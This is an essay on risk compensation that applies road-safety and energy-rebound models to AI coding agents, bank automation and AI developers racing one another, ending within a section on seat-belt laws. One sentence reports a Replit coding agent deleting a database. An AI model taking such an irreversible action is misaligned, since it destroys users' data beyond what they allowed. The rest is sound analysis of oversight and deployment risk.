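# Risk compensation and rising exposure: when safer technology, including better-behaved AI, does not reduce total harm

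## Why harm per use and total harm can move in opposite directions

Risk compensation occurs when a gain in safety leads people or companies to take more risks, which cancels some or all of the gain. Drivers with better brakes may follow the car in front more closely. A company whose software makes fewer mistakes may stop checking its output. The idea has its longest history in road safety, where the economist Sam Peltzman claimed in 1975 that drivers had largely offset the benefit of safer cars by driving more dangerously. Some writers therefore call it the "Peltzman effect", as trammell explains in *Notes on risk compensation* (2024). Others have applied the idea to artificial intelligence. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* introduces an interactive model of rivalry between AI companies. It says that risk compensation usually reduces the benefit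 of a safety technology without eliminating it, but that competition between companies can increase risk compensation until the benefit is gone.

Harm per use and total harm are easy to confuse. Harm per use is the expected damage from one mile of driving, one flight, or one task that a machine performs. Total harm is the sum over all the miles, flights or tasks, so it can rise while harm per use falls if use grows fast enough. Nilsson (2004) observed in *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model* that once road safety analysts have calculated a risk, they very often stop showing the amount of traffic used to calculate it.

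### The four factors

Total harm, H, is the product of four factors:

H = N × p × u × s

The running example is an AI coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software and run commands for a user, often over many steps.

Exposure, N, is how much people use the technology. For the agent, take it as the number of tasks per month.

The per-use rate, p, is the probability that the agent goes wrong in one task, for instance by overwriting files the user wanted to keep. It depends on both the task and the model. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) assigns each step a small chance h of a harmful action, so the chance of at least one harmful action over T steps without a review is 1 − (1 − h)^T. If h is one in 10,000, a 50-step task goes wrong about 0.5% of the time and a 100-step task about 1%. (The paper calls this growth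 faster than proportional, but its formula gives slightly less than a doubling.) Users who hand over longer tasks therefore raise p even if the model behaves no worse at any step.

The uncaught share, u, is the fraction of errors that no person or automatic check stops before they do harm. A programmer who reads every line will catch errors that one who skims will miss, and skimming seems to be common. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced developers who oversee coding agents take shortcuts by treating the agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do and assuming that code is correct if it passes its unit tests (small automatic checks of individual parts).

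Severity, s, is the average damage an uncaught error does. It depends heavily on what the agent can access. A mistake in a test folder takes a few minutes to fix, whereas *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists a coding agent from the company Replit deleting a database as a high-harm failure, because nobody can reverse such an action.

Since the factors multiply, proportional changes in them multiply too. Suppose a developer releases a much better-behaved version of the agent, and the following happens:

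| Factor | Before | After | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (N) | 1 million tasks | 3 million tasks | 3 |
| Per-use rate (p) | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| Uncaught share (u) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Severity (s) | $100 | $120 | 1.2 |
| Total harm (H) | $200,000 | $216,000 | 1.08 |

The model misbehaves a fifth as often, and harm per task falls from 20 cents to about 7 cents, but total harm rises by 8%. This increase required all three of the other changes. Total harm would have fallen to $180,000 if severity had stayed at $100, to $144,000 if users had kept checking as carefully as before, and to $72,000 if exposure had stayed at a million tasks.

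This way of calculating harm is old. Nilsson calculates the expected number of injured people by multiplying exposure, accidents per unit of exposure, and injured people per accident. *Traffic safety*, Connected Automated Driving's guide to evaluating automated vehicles, uses the same three dimensions of exposure, risk and consequence. For AI, the uncaught share is a separate factor because someone can often check an agent's work before it takes effect, while nobody can check a collision before it happens.

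Nilsson's version of the formula always holds because the denominators cancel, so it is an accounting identity and doesn't show what causes what. It also covers only harm that begins with an error. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, points out that a system can also do harm through misuse or while working exactly as its designers intended. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of surveillance, where more accurate classification means fewer mistakes, and so a lower p, but more opportunity for harm.

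### The published version for automated systems

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, give nearly the same accounting for a single decision:

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

Here F is a failure of the system, H is the event that harm occurs (not total harm), S is the size of the loss, and A is the level of automation, from 0 to 1. P(F) corresponds to p. The middle term, the probability that a failure turns into harm at a given level of automation, corresponds to u, and the average loss when harm occurs corresponds to s. Multiplying the product of these three terms by the number of decisions gives the total. Srivastava and Sah prove that, if carrying out a faulty output always does harm, the middle term equals the probability that the system carries it out. A firm can therefore influence this term by, for example, changing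 how fast staff detect an error and whether they can override the machine.

In their worked example, which uses invented figures, a bank uses AI to decide 1,000 credit applications a month. The model fails in 3% of cases, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. With almost no human oversight, 85% of failures go through, and the bank loses $1,275,000 a month. With human review, 15% go through, and it loses $225,000.

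The derivation assumes that giving the model more authority does not itself change its probability of failure, so P(F | A) = P(F), where A is the level of automation. Srivastava and Sah concede that this may not hold if a firm tests a highly automated system more rigorously, or if the system meets more unusual cases because it handles more decisions. *R-BED* drops the assumption and measures every factor for the system as the firm has configured it.

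Risk compensation concerns the reverse link, in which the failure probability affects how much automation people choose. The assumption allows for that link, and some guidance on AI recommends it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to consider an agent's demonstrated performance when deciding when to relax approval requirements, so that the agent gains autonomy by performing well.

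The same response follows from Srivastava and Sah's theory of the cheapest level of automation. They add up the cost of running the system, the cost of oversight and the expected loss, and show that the level of automation with the lowest total rises as P(F) falls. If human review costs their bank $100,000 a month, the figure they suggest, then at a failure rate of 0.3% the bank would bear $122,500 with review ($22,500 in losses plus $100,000 for the reviewers) and $127,500 without it. At 0.25%, it would bear $118,750 with review and $106,250 without. A bank that minimises its costs would therefore drop the review when the failure rate fell from 0.3% to 0.25%, and its losses from failures would rise from $22,500 to $106,250.

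Yet if a bank went from 3% to 0.25% in one step, those losses would fall from $225,000 to $106,250, though they would have fallen to $18,750 had the reviewers stayed. So the same rule can raise harm or only cancel part of an improvement, depending on where the bank starts. How often real firms are near such a threshold is an empirical question, and Srivastava and Sah leave testing their framework to future work. They also leave open whether firms give higher-stakes decisions to systems that are more automated, in which case s would rise along with u.

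### The offset share

A single number can express how much of an expected gain disappears:

offset share = 1 − (actual reduction in harm ÷ expected reduction in harm)

The expected reduction is the reduction that would occur if people behaved as before. For the bank that moves from 3% to 0.25% and drops its reviewers, the expected reduction is $206,250 and the actual reduction is $118,750, so the offset share is about 0.42. An offset share of 0 means that the whole gain remains, and 1 means that none of it does. A share above 1 is backfire, meaning that the safety gain increased harm. For the coding agent, the fall in p alone would have cut harm from $200,000 to $40,000, a reduction of $160,000. Harm instead rose by $16,000, so the offset share is 1.1 if the safety gain caused all the other changes.

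Energy economists call the same measure the "rebound effect". *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, 2015) gives the example of an efficient air conditioner that should save 10 kilowatt-hours a year. If the owner responds by running it more and uses 1 extra kilowatt-hour, the rebound is 10%.

Suppose a safety gain multiplies p by r, and the behaviour it causes multiplies the product of exposure, uncaught share and severity by k. The offset share is then r(k − 1) ÷ (1 − r), and the gain backfires, raising total harm, only if k is greater than 1/r. If p falls fivefold, the product of the other three factors must grow fivefold to cancel the gain, but if p falls by 10%, growth of about 11% is enough. A small improvement therefore takes much less growth to cancel than a large one, although a large improvement may well provoke a larger response.

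Road-safety research has a close equivalent. Leonard Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, relates the actual change in safety to the change that engineers would expect if nobody altered their behaviour:

actual change = (1 + f) × expected change

The feedback parameter f is the offset share with its sign reversed. If f is 0, users do not respond. If it is between −1 and 0, their response cancels part of the expected safety gain. At −1 it cancels the whole gain, and below −1 the measure reduces safety. Evans also allows for f above 0, where users become more careful and safety improves by more than expected.

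Evans describes an experiment that comes close to measuring the offset share. Drivers in a stationary car judged the last moment at which they would cross in front of an oncoming car. Giving their car more acceleration added 0.50 seconds of safety margin, but the drivers then accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter. The offset share was therefore 0.74, measured in seconds of margin rather than in crashes.

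At the other extreme, a five-year study of pedestrian crossings found that vehicles hit 177 pedestrians at 400 painted crosswalks and 31 at 400 unpainted ones. Nearly three times as many people used the painted crossings, and the rate per pedestrian was about twice as high. Evans considers this clear evidence of backfire and suspects that the paint gave pedestrians a false sense of security. However, the comparison does not rule out that officials had painted the more dangerous crossings. For most measures, Evans thinks the data are too uncertain to give a specific value of f and assigns only a range.

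Evans also objected, fairly, to the term "risk compensation" because it assumes an explanation for the effect it names. A measured offset share of 0.4 does not by itself establish that anyone felt safer and took more risk.

### Compensation, ordinary growth and replacement

Use of a technology can grow for several reasons, and the growth in N looks the same in each case. People may use a coding agent more because it has become safer, as when a firm gives the new version access to customer records that it withheld from the old one. Only this kind of growth is risk compensation. People may also use the agent more because it has become cheaper or more capable, and would have done so even if its behaviour had not improved. Total harm may rise in that case too, but the safety gain did not cause the rise and made it smaller than it would have been.

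The offset share depends heavily on how much of the rise in use the safety gain caused. In the coding agent example, suppose again that the safety gain caused the changes in checking and severity. If it also caused the whole threefold rise in use, the offset share is 1.1. Now suppose that lower prices would have doubled use anyway, and that the safety gain caused only the further rise from 2 million tasks to 3 million. Without the safety gain, harm would have been $400,000. With the gain but no change in people's behaviour in response, harm would have been $80,000. The actual harm of $216,000 gives an offset share of about 0.43. If price explains all the growth in use, the offset share drops to 0.2. The four factors before and after are identical in all three cases, so calculating the offset share also requires knowing or estimating what people would have done without the improvement.

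It is hard to isolate how a single improvement changes use, because improvements tend to come together. Gillingham and colleagues distinguish a gain in efficiency that leaves the rest of the product unchanged from one that comes with other changes. In one field experiment, households received efficient washing machines that were also larger and gentler on clothes, and they washed more clothes per load, partly because the drum was larger. A new AI model that is better behaved, more capable and cheaper poses the same problem. Gillingham and colleagues also warn against inferring backfire, where extra use outweighs the saving, from the fact that efficiency and energy use have both risen for a century, since economic growth would have raised energy use anyway. In the studies they trust most, consumers' extra use of the more efficient product cancels between 5% and 40% of the expected saving,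 and they find little support for backfire.

In replacement, the extra use takes the place of something more dangerous. Evans cites limited-access freeways, which cut crash risk by removing intersections. On some American rural roads, deaths per mile were more than nine times those on urban Interstate highways. When traffic moves from such a road to one as safe as an urban Interstate, deaths on the safer road rise but total deaths fall, unless the new road attracts an enormous amount of extra driving.

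The same could be true of the coding agent. Suppose that human programmers used to do the 2 million additional tasks, and that their uncaught mistakes cost 10 cents a task, or $200,000 in total. Harm from the agent still rises from $200,000 to $216,000, but harm from all 3 million tasks falls from $400,000 to $216,000. If nobody would otherwise have done the 2 million tasks, only the value of the work itself can offset the increase in harm.

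## Why people may take more risk when a product becomes safer

Road researchers were arguing about risk compensation decades before Peltzman's 1975 paper. In 1949 the British researcher R. J. Smeed described a common belief that better roads merely let motorists drive faster and so leave the number of accidents unchanged. Smeed, whom Evans quotes in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, thought this would nearly always happen to some extent, but saw no reason why it should exactly cancel the safety gain. Two later theories disagree about how much of the gain is lost. In the economic account, the loss depends on what people want and what their situation allows, so it could be a small part of the gain, all of it, or more than all of it. The psychologist Gerald Wilde argued that in the long run all of the gain is lost, unless people become less willing to take risks.

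### Safety as a price cut

Peltzman assumed that a driver trades off the chance of dying against "driving intensity", which includes speed and thrills. More intensity means more risk. Seat belts and a padded instrument panel make death less likely at the same speed, so drivers may choose more intensity, just as people usually buy more of something when its price falls.

LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, a textbook chapter on Peltzman's theory, works through an example. Let x be the driver's accident risk, y the driving intensity and F the quality of the car's safety features:

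y = F × x

The driver maximises (1 − x) × y, where x is risk, y is intensity and y = F × x. Substituting for y gives F × x(1 − x), which is largest at x = 0.5 whatever the value of F. With F = 1, the driver chooses an intensity of 0.5 and accepts a 50% risk. (The chapter uses unrealistically high risks to make its graphs readable.) If F doubles, an engineer who assumes the driving won't change will predict a 25% risk. But the driver doubles the intensity to 1, which keeps the risk at 50% and makes the offset share 1.

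With this utility function, two effects on risk cancel out. The driver now gives up less safety for each increase in intensity, which encourages more intensity and more risk (economists call this the substitution effect). But the better car also leaves the driver better off, and someone who is better off will want to use part of the gain to lower their risk (the income effect). If heavy traffic keeps the driver from going above an intensity of 0.8, doubling F lowers the risk to 40%. The risk falls by 10 percentage points, rather than the 25 it would have fallen had intensity stayed the same, so the offset share is 0.6.

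So the theory predicts that drivers will respond but doesn't predict by how much. Noland (2013), in *From theory to practice in road safety policy*, credits a 1977 paper by O'Neill with the first full model of this kind. In O'Neill's model, drivers choose a speed, and the way risk rises with speed determines whether they offset none, some, all or more than all of a safety gain. In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (2016), Peltzman calls his 1975 study "a primitive piece of work" and says that critics accept the basic theory of an offsetting response but disagree about its size in particular cases.

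Noland dislikes the image of the reckless driver that Peltzman's wording suggests. Parents with a safer car may let a teenager drive it unsupervised, and commuters may switch from public transport, which is safer still, to driving. People may also just travel more. In these cases nobody drives worse, and the offset comes mostly through exposure (N). Noland also points out that people value the extra travel, so a cost-benefit analysis should count it. That seems right, so an offset share of 0.6 does not mean that 60% of the benefit was wasted. The argument is weaker for people outside the car, such as pedestrians, who get no protection from a driver's seat belt but may suffer if the driver goes faster. Noland adds that pedestrians should respond to more reckless drivers by taking more care, which Peltzman's account overlooks.

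Evans doubts that drivers weigh costs and benefits in anything like this way. A survey in Kuwait one August found that 30% of car occupants were not going anywhere in particular but driving around to keep cool, so they can hardly have been trying to save time. It is also hard to imagine a drunk driver speeding to get home three minutes earlier. Noland replies that policy only requires a model of how drivers respond on average, not of how each driver balances risk against time from moment to moment. This is a reasonable defence, but drivers still have to notice that something has changed, and Noland concedes that they misjudge both the danger of driving faster and the time it saves.

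### Wilde's thermostat

In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, Wilde (1982) made the more ambitious argument that the accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk that a population is willing to accept. Wilde called this the target level of risk.

Wilde's entry in the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011), a reference work on occupational safety, gives the fullest explanation. In this account, road users compare the accident risk they perceive with a target level. If the risk seems lower than the target, they drive faster or more often, and if it seems higher, they take more care. Their combined actions produce the year's accidents, which affect how dangerous the survivors think the roads are, and the cycle repeats. Wilde compares this process to a thermostat. Opening a window cools a room for a while, but the heating then comes on, and the average temperature changes permanently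 only if someone resets the thermostat. Better brakes or wider roads would likewise change the accident rate only until drivers adjust.

Wilde also imagines a cigarette that is half as deadly as today's but otherwise identical. If health is the only thing that stops people from smoking more, smokers will smoke twice as much, and each smoker's risk will stay the same. Fewer smokers will quit and more people will start, so smoking will kill more people in total. Wilde predicts that people will then give up other unhealthy habits that they enjoy less, until total deaths from lifestyle return to about their old level. In the harm formula, the safer cigarette backfires when only smoking deaths are counted, but the offset share across all risky habits is 1.

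The two theories are similar in that Wilde's target level of risk also comes from a trade-off. It is the level at which people expect the greatest overall benefit from how much they drive and how they do it. The driver in the textbook example behaves as Wilde would predict, since the best risk is 50% however safe the car is. An economist would treat this as a special case that follows from one choice of utility function, while Wilde treats it as the general rule. Wilde would therefore expect the accident rate to return to its earlier level if engineers made cars safer and nothing else changed. An economist would have to measure the long-run effect.

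The theories also lead to different advice. Wilde argues that governments should try to change what people want, for instance by rewarding drivers and workers who avoid accidents. He cites a review of more than 120 evaluations of workplace safety programmes, which found that incentives and recognition generally worked better than engineering improvements. But this doesn't help much in choosing between the theories. An economist would also expect a bonus for safe work to reduce accidents, and engineering improvements could still reduce accidents even if they work less well than incentives.

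### Objections to homeostasis and Wilde's replies

The most direct objection is that accident rates vary far too much. Besides the ninefold gap between some rural roads and urban Interstates, Evans points to the American road death rate per mile, which was more than ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988. Risk also varies within a single trip, since driving through an intersection is far more dangerous than driving between intersections.

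Wilde replies that deaths per mile are the wrong measure. He expects homeostasis to hold the accident rate steady per hour on the road or per head of population, and people can respond to a lower rate per mile by travelling further and faster. In the ILO Encyclopaedia, he says that accidents per head showed no downward trend over the twentieth century, after allowing for periods of high unemployment, although accidents per kilometre fell a great deal.

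This reply is much more plausible for deaths per head than for deaths per hour. If deaths per mile fall to a tenth, deaths per hour stay constant only if average speeds rise tenfold, which they did not. Deaths per head could have stayed constant if people drove ten times as far, which is at least possible, but Noland reports that Sweden and the United Kingdom cut deaths and injuries dramatically over about 40 years, both per head and per kilometre.

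A defender of homeostasis could answer that Swedes and Britons had become less willing to take risks. One objection is that this makes the theory hard to test, because nobody can observe a target level of risk. If researchers infer the target from the accident rate, any lasting fall in accidents becomes evidence of a lower target, and the theory can't be proved wrong. Evans complains that supporters reinterpreted the theory each time the data contradicted it, until it no longer predicted anything observable, and compares the debate to one about whether the earth is flat. The theory also allows for a delay of unspecified length before people notice that risk has changed, so a researcher who finds fewer accidents five years after a safety measure can't rule out that the rate will go back up in the sixth.

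*Risk homeostasis theory and its promise for improved safety* reports that road deaths per head in seven countries rose and fell with the economy. Wilde interprets this as a change in how much risk people accept in return for the benefits of driving. If economic conditions determine this target level of risk, one can predict it without looking at accidents first. But the economic account makes much the same prediction, because people have more reason to drive and to hurry when business is good.

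Wilde's best-known case is Sweden and Iceland's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right. Serious accidents fell sharply after the change and later returned to their earlier trend. In Wilde, Robertson and Pless's published debate, *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, Wilde attributes the temporary fall to drivers being more cautious until they learned that the roads were less dangerous than they had feared. This is good evidence that people respond to the danger they perceive and correct their misjudgments of it. But the switch made the roads temporarily unfamiliar without making them permanently safer, so it can't show that people offset a permanent safety improvement.

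A Finnish study that Wilde cites comes closer to supporting the theory. Researchers installed reflector posts, which make the edge of the road easier to see at night, on 548 km of randomly selected highway and compared it with 586 km that had none. Drivers went faster in the dark where there were posts, and the accident rate per kilometre did not fall. This suggests an offset share of about 1 or more, but for only one safety measure. Evans's survey of other measures found offsets of many sizes, and a few cases of complete compensation are far from enough to support a theory that requires it every time.

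Critics also doubt that people could regulate their risk so precisely, because serious crashes are too rare for most drivers to learn from. Näätänen and Summala proposed a rival theory in 1974, in which drivers ordinarily feel no risk and react only when it passes some threshold. Noland describes a later simulator study that found such a threshold, with people's feelings of risk starting to increase only above a certain speed. Below that speed, drivers would feel no change in risk that they could respond to.

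Wilde answers that individual mistakes don't matter if they average out. A thermostat with an insensitive thermometer lets the temperature swing more widely, but the average stays the same. Only a consistent mistake, such as a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, would keep actual risk away from the target. This reply is coherent, but it concedes a lot, because people who consistently fail to notice an improvement, such as a stronger beam inside a car door, will keep its benefit indefinitely.

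Simulator evidence does not settle whether people fully offset a change in risk. Hoyes et al., in *Risk homeostasis theory*, found that drivers in a simulator overcompensated for a change in risk on certain driving behaviours, and counted this as support for Wilde. But overcompensating on some behaviours does not mean that overall risk returned to its earlier level, and people in a simulator are in no danger. According to Noland, most researchers now accept that people adapt to safety measures to some extent, but not that they cancel the benefit completely.

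### When to expect compensation

In a 2000 lecture on injury prevention, James Hedlund proposed four rules for predicting when compensation will be large. According to the rules, people compensate only if they know about the safety measure, it affects them, they have a reason to change their behavior, and they are free to do so. Compensation should be small if any of these conditions fails.

Evans's evidence strongly supports the condition that people must know a product has become safer before they take more risk with it. Evans found no case in which road users responded measurably to a safety change they could not see. Drivers respond readily to changes in brakes, tyres and headlights, which they notice every time they drive.

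The "affects them" condition is more complicated, because a person may know about a measure without feeling safer. Hedlund suggests asking whether cyclists feel safer in a helmet, and expects compensation if they do. Evans distinguishes the chance of crashing from the consequences of a crash. Drivers regularly experience near misses but almost never fatal crashes, so a device that only makes crashes less deadly should change their behaviour less than one that makes the car easier to control. Someone driving a car packed with dynamite would be very careful, but Evans thinks this is because death would then be a real prospect instead of an abstract one.

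Bjoernskau argues in *Hypotheses on risk compensation* that drivers take more risk only if they have both a motive and some way to act on it. Drivers have a great deal of freedom because they choose their own speed and following distance. People in many workplaces have much less, and sport is in between. Hedlund observes that some ice hockey and American football players became more violent, though within the rules, once they had protective equipment, and that in some cases the rules then changed to stop them.

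One experiment casts doubt on the condition that people must know about a safety measure to compensate for it. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, told participants that they were wearing an eye tracker, which was mounted on a bicycle helmet for some and on a baseball cap for others. The people in helmets took more risks in laboratory tests, even though they didn't think of the helmet as protection and it couldn't have protected them in those tests. Gamble and Walker suggest that the helmet unconsciously brought safety to mind. If so, a safety measure could lead people to take more risk even in activities it doesn't make safer. But this was a single experiment that measured risk taking in a laboratory, and it is weak evidence against the many cases in which drivers failed to respond to things they couldn't see.

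A company that uses the coding agent from the previous section could easily meet all four conditions. The developer would advertise a better-behaved version, so the company would know about it, and the company's programmers would find fewer mistakes. The company would save money by checking less, and it could stop checking whenever it liked. If a regulator required a person to approve every change to a live database, the company would not meet the last condition for that kind of work.

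### Trammell's model of an AI developer

The driver and the programmer both decide how to use a product that someone else has made safer. Philip Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* applies the same idea to an AI developer deciding how powerful a system to release. One possible example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. Trammell suggests that because this makes a model more reliable, companies may be comfortable releasing more capable and possibly more dangerous models than they otherwise would.

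The model has two quantities. S is the amount of safety work that people outside the company have done, and C is how capable the company's AI is or how widely the company deploys it. The AI either causes a catastrophe that kills everyone or turns out to be safe. The probability of survival is

P = exp(−C/S)

so it falls as C rises, and additional safety work makes any given C less dangerous.

The developer's utility is 0 in a catastrophe and C + k otherwise. The constant k is the value the developer places on life without AI, compared with a catastrophe. If k is positive, the developer has something to lose even before building anything. The developer therefore chooses C to maximise

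exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

Setting the derivative with respect to C to zero gives 1 − (C + k)/S = 0, and so

C = S − k

If S is less than k, S − k is negative, so the developer chooses C = 0. If S is greater than k, the developer chooses C = S − k, so each additional unit of safety work leads to one additional unit of capability. Substituting this choice into the survival probability gives P = exp(−1 + k/S).

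Suppose first that k = 0, meaning that the developer considers life without AI as bad as a catastrophe. The developer then sets C equal to S, and the chance of survival is exp(−1), or about 37%, no matter how much safety work anyone does. As with the driver in the textbook, doubling S allows the developer to double C at the same risk, and with k = 0 the developer always wants to. The result doesn't depend on the exact shape of the survival curve. If survival is instead 1 − C²/S, the developer chooses C so that the chance of survival is always two-thirds.

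A positive k is more realistic and makes the outcome worse. When S is small, even a modest AI is very dangerous, and the developer would be gambling a life worth having for little gain. The developer therefore builds nothing and survival is certain. Once S exceeds k, building becomes worthwhile and the chance of survival starts to fall. As S grows further, C becomes large compared with k, so what the developer could lose by gambling matters less and less next to what a more capable AI would add. The chance of survival keeps falling towards 37%. (It rises with S only if k is negative, which would mean that the developer considers life without AI worse than a catastrophe.)

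This assumes that capability can increase without limit. Trammell therefore adds a maximum, the level of C that the developer would choose if safety were no concern at all. With k = 1 and a maximum of 3, the results are as follows:

| Safety work (S) | Chosen capability (C) | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.74 |

The chance of survival falls until S = 4, where the developer reaches the maximum C, and then recovers because C can't rise any further. Doubling S from 2 to 4 would have raised survival from 0.61 to 0.78 if the developer had kept C at 1. Survival instead fell to 0.47, so the offset share was about 1.8. From S = 4 onwards, the offset share is 0. Survival returns to its S = 2 level only at S = 6, which requires three times as much safety work.

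Trammell considers the sudden switch at the maximum unrealistic and expects the response to fade gradually. Compensation should be large when people would do much more of something if they didn't fear an accident. Heroin, for instance, currently kills fewer people than alcohol, but Trammell expects that if it were only as dangerous as alcohol, more people would eventually use it and it would kill more. An airline has little to gain from flying recklessly, so further safety work on planes mostly reduces crashes. A stock-car driver can win a race by going slightly faster, and so has much more reason to respond to a safety improvement by speeding up.

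The developer in this model also knows exactly how dangerous the AI is. If the developer instead believes there has been twice as much safety work as there really has, then with k = 1 and S = 2 it chooses C = 3 instead of 1, and survival drops from 0.61 to 0.22. Overestimating safety work by a constant factor makes the outcome worse but does not reverse the effect of further safety work. Compensation becomes stronger when the developer overestimates how much each new piece of safety work helps, and weaker when the developer underestimates it.

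Timing also matters, because the model assumes that the safety work comes first and the developer then reacts. If the developer has already committed to a value of C, more safety work raises the chance of survival. Trammell thinks that such delays are one reason why studies usually find that safety measures do some good, and why they may miss compensation that comes later.

### Whether developers are holding back

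The model's bleakest results require a developer who is holding back and would go much further if it were safe. A commenter on Trammell's post called this "meaningful restraint" and doubted that it existed in 2024. If companies are already building and deploying AI about as fast as they can, they have no restraint to relax, so safety work reduces risk without leading them to take more. The commenter thought this might remain true until AI development ends in success or disaster.

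The commenter also argued that much safety work would be valuable even if developers do hold back. The greatest danger may then come from whichever developer is most optimistic about the risks, since that developer is the most likely to go ahead alone. Research that gives everyone a similar and accurate picture of the danger would make this less likely. This is a good point, but the model has only one developer, so it can't represent disagreement between developers.

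Trammell agreed that there was not much restraint at the time, but thought there was a good chance this would change. A more advanced AI might offer enormous benefits if it worked and a serious risk of catastrophe if it did not, and a developer might then stop well short of the maximum out of fear. In the model, more advanced technology raises the maximum value of C. If k = 1 and the maximum is 3, safety work that raises S from 5 to 10 raises the chance of survival from 0.55 to 0.74. If new technology has raised the maximum to 20, the developer responds to the same safety work by increasing C from 4 to 9, and the chance of survival falls from 0.45 to 0.41.

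The two disagreed more about when the model would apply than about the model itself. Trammell did not claim to know whether compensation would be large for AI. Companies' behavior could provide evidence, such as whether they delay or cancel releases over safety concerns and whether they go ahead after safety improves. If a company withholds a model only because it fears an accident, further safety work could lead it to release the model.

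### Several developers in competition

When there is more than one developer, each has to consider what the others will do. Robert Trager, Allan Dafoe, Nicholas Emery-Xu and their co-authors have studied risk compensation in models of this situation. In a related interactive model by Modeling Cooperation, strong enough competition can turn a partial offset of the safety gain into a complete one. Trammell also considers compensation a greater worry in an arms race than for a single developer, because a small lead can be worth a great deal. Compensation is greater in stock-car racing for roughly the same reason.

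A much simpler contest illustrates why. Two developers compete for a prize of fixed value, and each receives a share in proportion to its capability. Their chance of survival is P = exp(−(C₁ + C₂)/S), where safety work raises S, and a catastrophe leaves both with nothing. A lone developer who was sure of the whole prize would keep C close to zero, because more capability would add danger and no reward. With two developers, each wants to be slightly ahead of the other. If both have capability C, a small increase by one raises its share at a proportional rate of 1/(2C) and lowers the chance of survival at a proportional rate of 1/S. Neither gains by changing its capability when these rates are equal, at C = S/2. Combined capability is then S, so the chance of survival is 37% however much safety work anyone does.

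The added capability therefore offsets the whole safety gain, even though the race does not make the prize more valuable. Both developers would be better off if they could agree to keep C low, but each would then gain by breaking the agreement. Trammell suggests combining safety work with a policy that limits C. If an enforceable rule held each developer in this contest to C = 1, doubling S from 4 to 8 would raise the chance of survival from 0.61 to 0.78.

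## Seat-belt laws and the test of whether drivers became more reckless

Peltzman's theory allows for an offset of any size, so the argument over seat belts has mostly been about measurement. It began with the first American car safety rules, of 1966, which made manufacturers fit belts and other safety devices to every vehicle. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without the devices. Peltzman wanted to know whether they had saved that many lives.

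### Peltzman's estimate and the first replies

Peltzman's 1975 study used economic and other variables to estimate what the death rate would have been without the safety rules, then compared that estimate with the actual rate. In Chicago Booth Review, Peltzman recalls that the research assistant who did the statistics could not find any benefit. The study concluded that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023), which puts the offset share at about 1.

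Peltzman estimated, however, that the rules had saved some people inside cars, but that more pedestrians had died and there had been more non-fatal accidents. This is the pattern to expect if better-protected drivers drive more dangerously. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, a version for the American Enterprise Institute, Peltzman (1975) more cautiously called the evidence "broadly consistent" with some increase in risk-taking.

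Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, rejected Peltzman's assumptions, model and data. One complaint was that Peltzman grouped motorcyclists with pedestrians and cyclists as people killed outside the car, although their deaths have different causes. If motorcycling becomes more popular, more people will die outside cars even if motorists drive as before. Robertson adjusted the model for the involvement of cars and motorcycles and removed some of Peltzman's indirect measures. The revised model implied that regulation had reduced deaths, and Robertson found no effect on pedestrians.

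Another critic challenged the equations themselves. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reports that the reconstructed equations were too unstable to be useful for prediction, and that Peltzman's two kinds of analysis disagreed about important factors. This objection seems to me more damaging to the headline result, because Peltzman's finding is that the actual death rate was about equal to the predicted one. If the prediction was 17% too low, the error would hide the entire benefit that engineers expected.

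Peltzman replied in the same journal in 1977 and has since conceded much about the method, telling Chicago Booth Review that an undergraduate who handed in that analysis today would have to redo it. But Peltzman still holds that the 1966 rules caused more accidents but less harmful ones, and that the number of drivers killed stayed the same. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, also used data over time and found some offsetting behaviour, but the engineering benefits appeared to be much larger.

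The 1966 rules were a poor test of whether seat belts made drivers more reckless, because they required manufacturers to fit belts but did not require anyone to wear them. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, put national belt use at 19% as late as 1985. A driver who leaves the belt unfastened has no extra protection to offset by driving less carefully. Laws that require people to wear belts are a better test, and American states began to pass them in December 1984, starting with New York.

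### Adams's comparison of countries

Other countries had passed belt laws in the 1970s. The British geographer John Adams compared road deaths in countries with and without such laws and argued that the laws had not delivered what their supporters promised. According to a commentary from FEE, a free-market think tank, Adams found no convincing proof of the predicted dramatic fall in deaths and thought belts might merely change who died.

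Comparisons like this one can mislead because countries differ in many ways besides their belt laws, and a country may pass a belt law at the same time as it lowers speed limits, runs a safety campaign or gets safer cars. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, make this criticism of studies that look at deaths before and after a single law. It applies at least as strongly to comparisons of a handful of countries. Adams's comparison is a reason to doubt the largest claims for belt laws, but it can't show that drivers cancelled the benefit.

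### Deaths outside the car

A seat belt protects only the person wearing it. If belts make drivers more reckless, pedestrians and cyclists face more danger with no added protection, so more of them should die. Deaths inside the car are harder to interpret because they reflect both the belt's protection and any change in driving.

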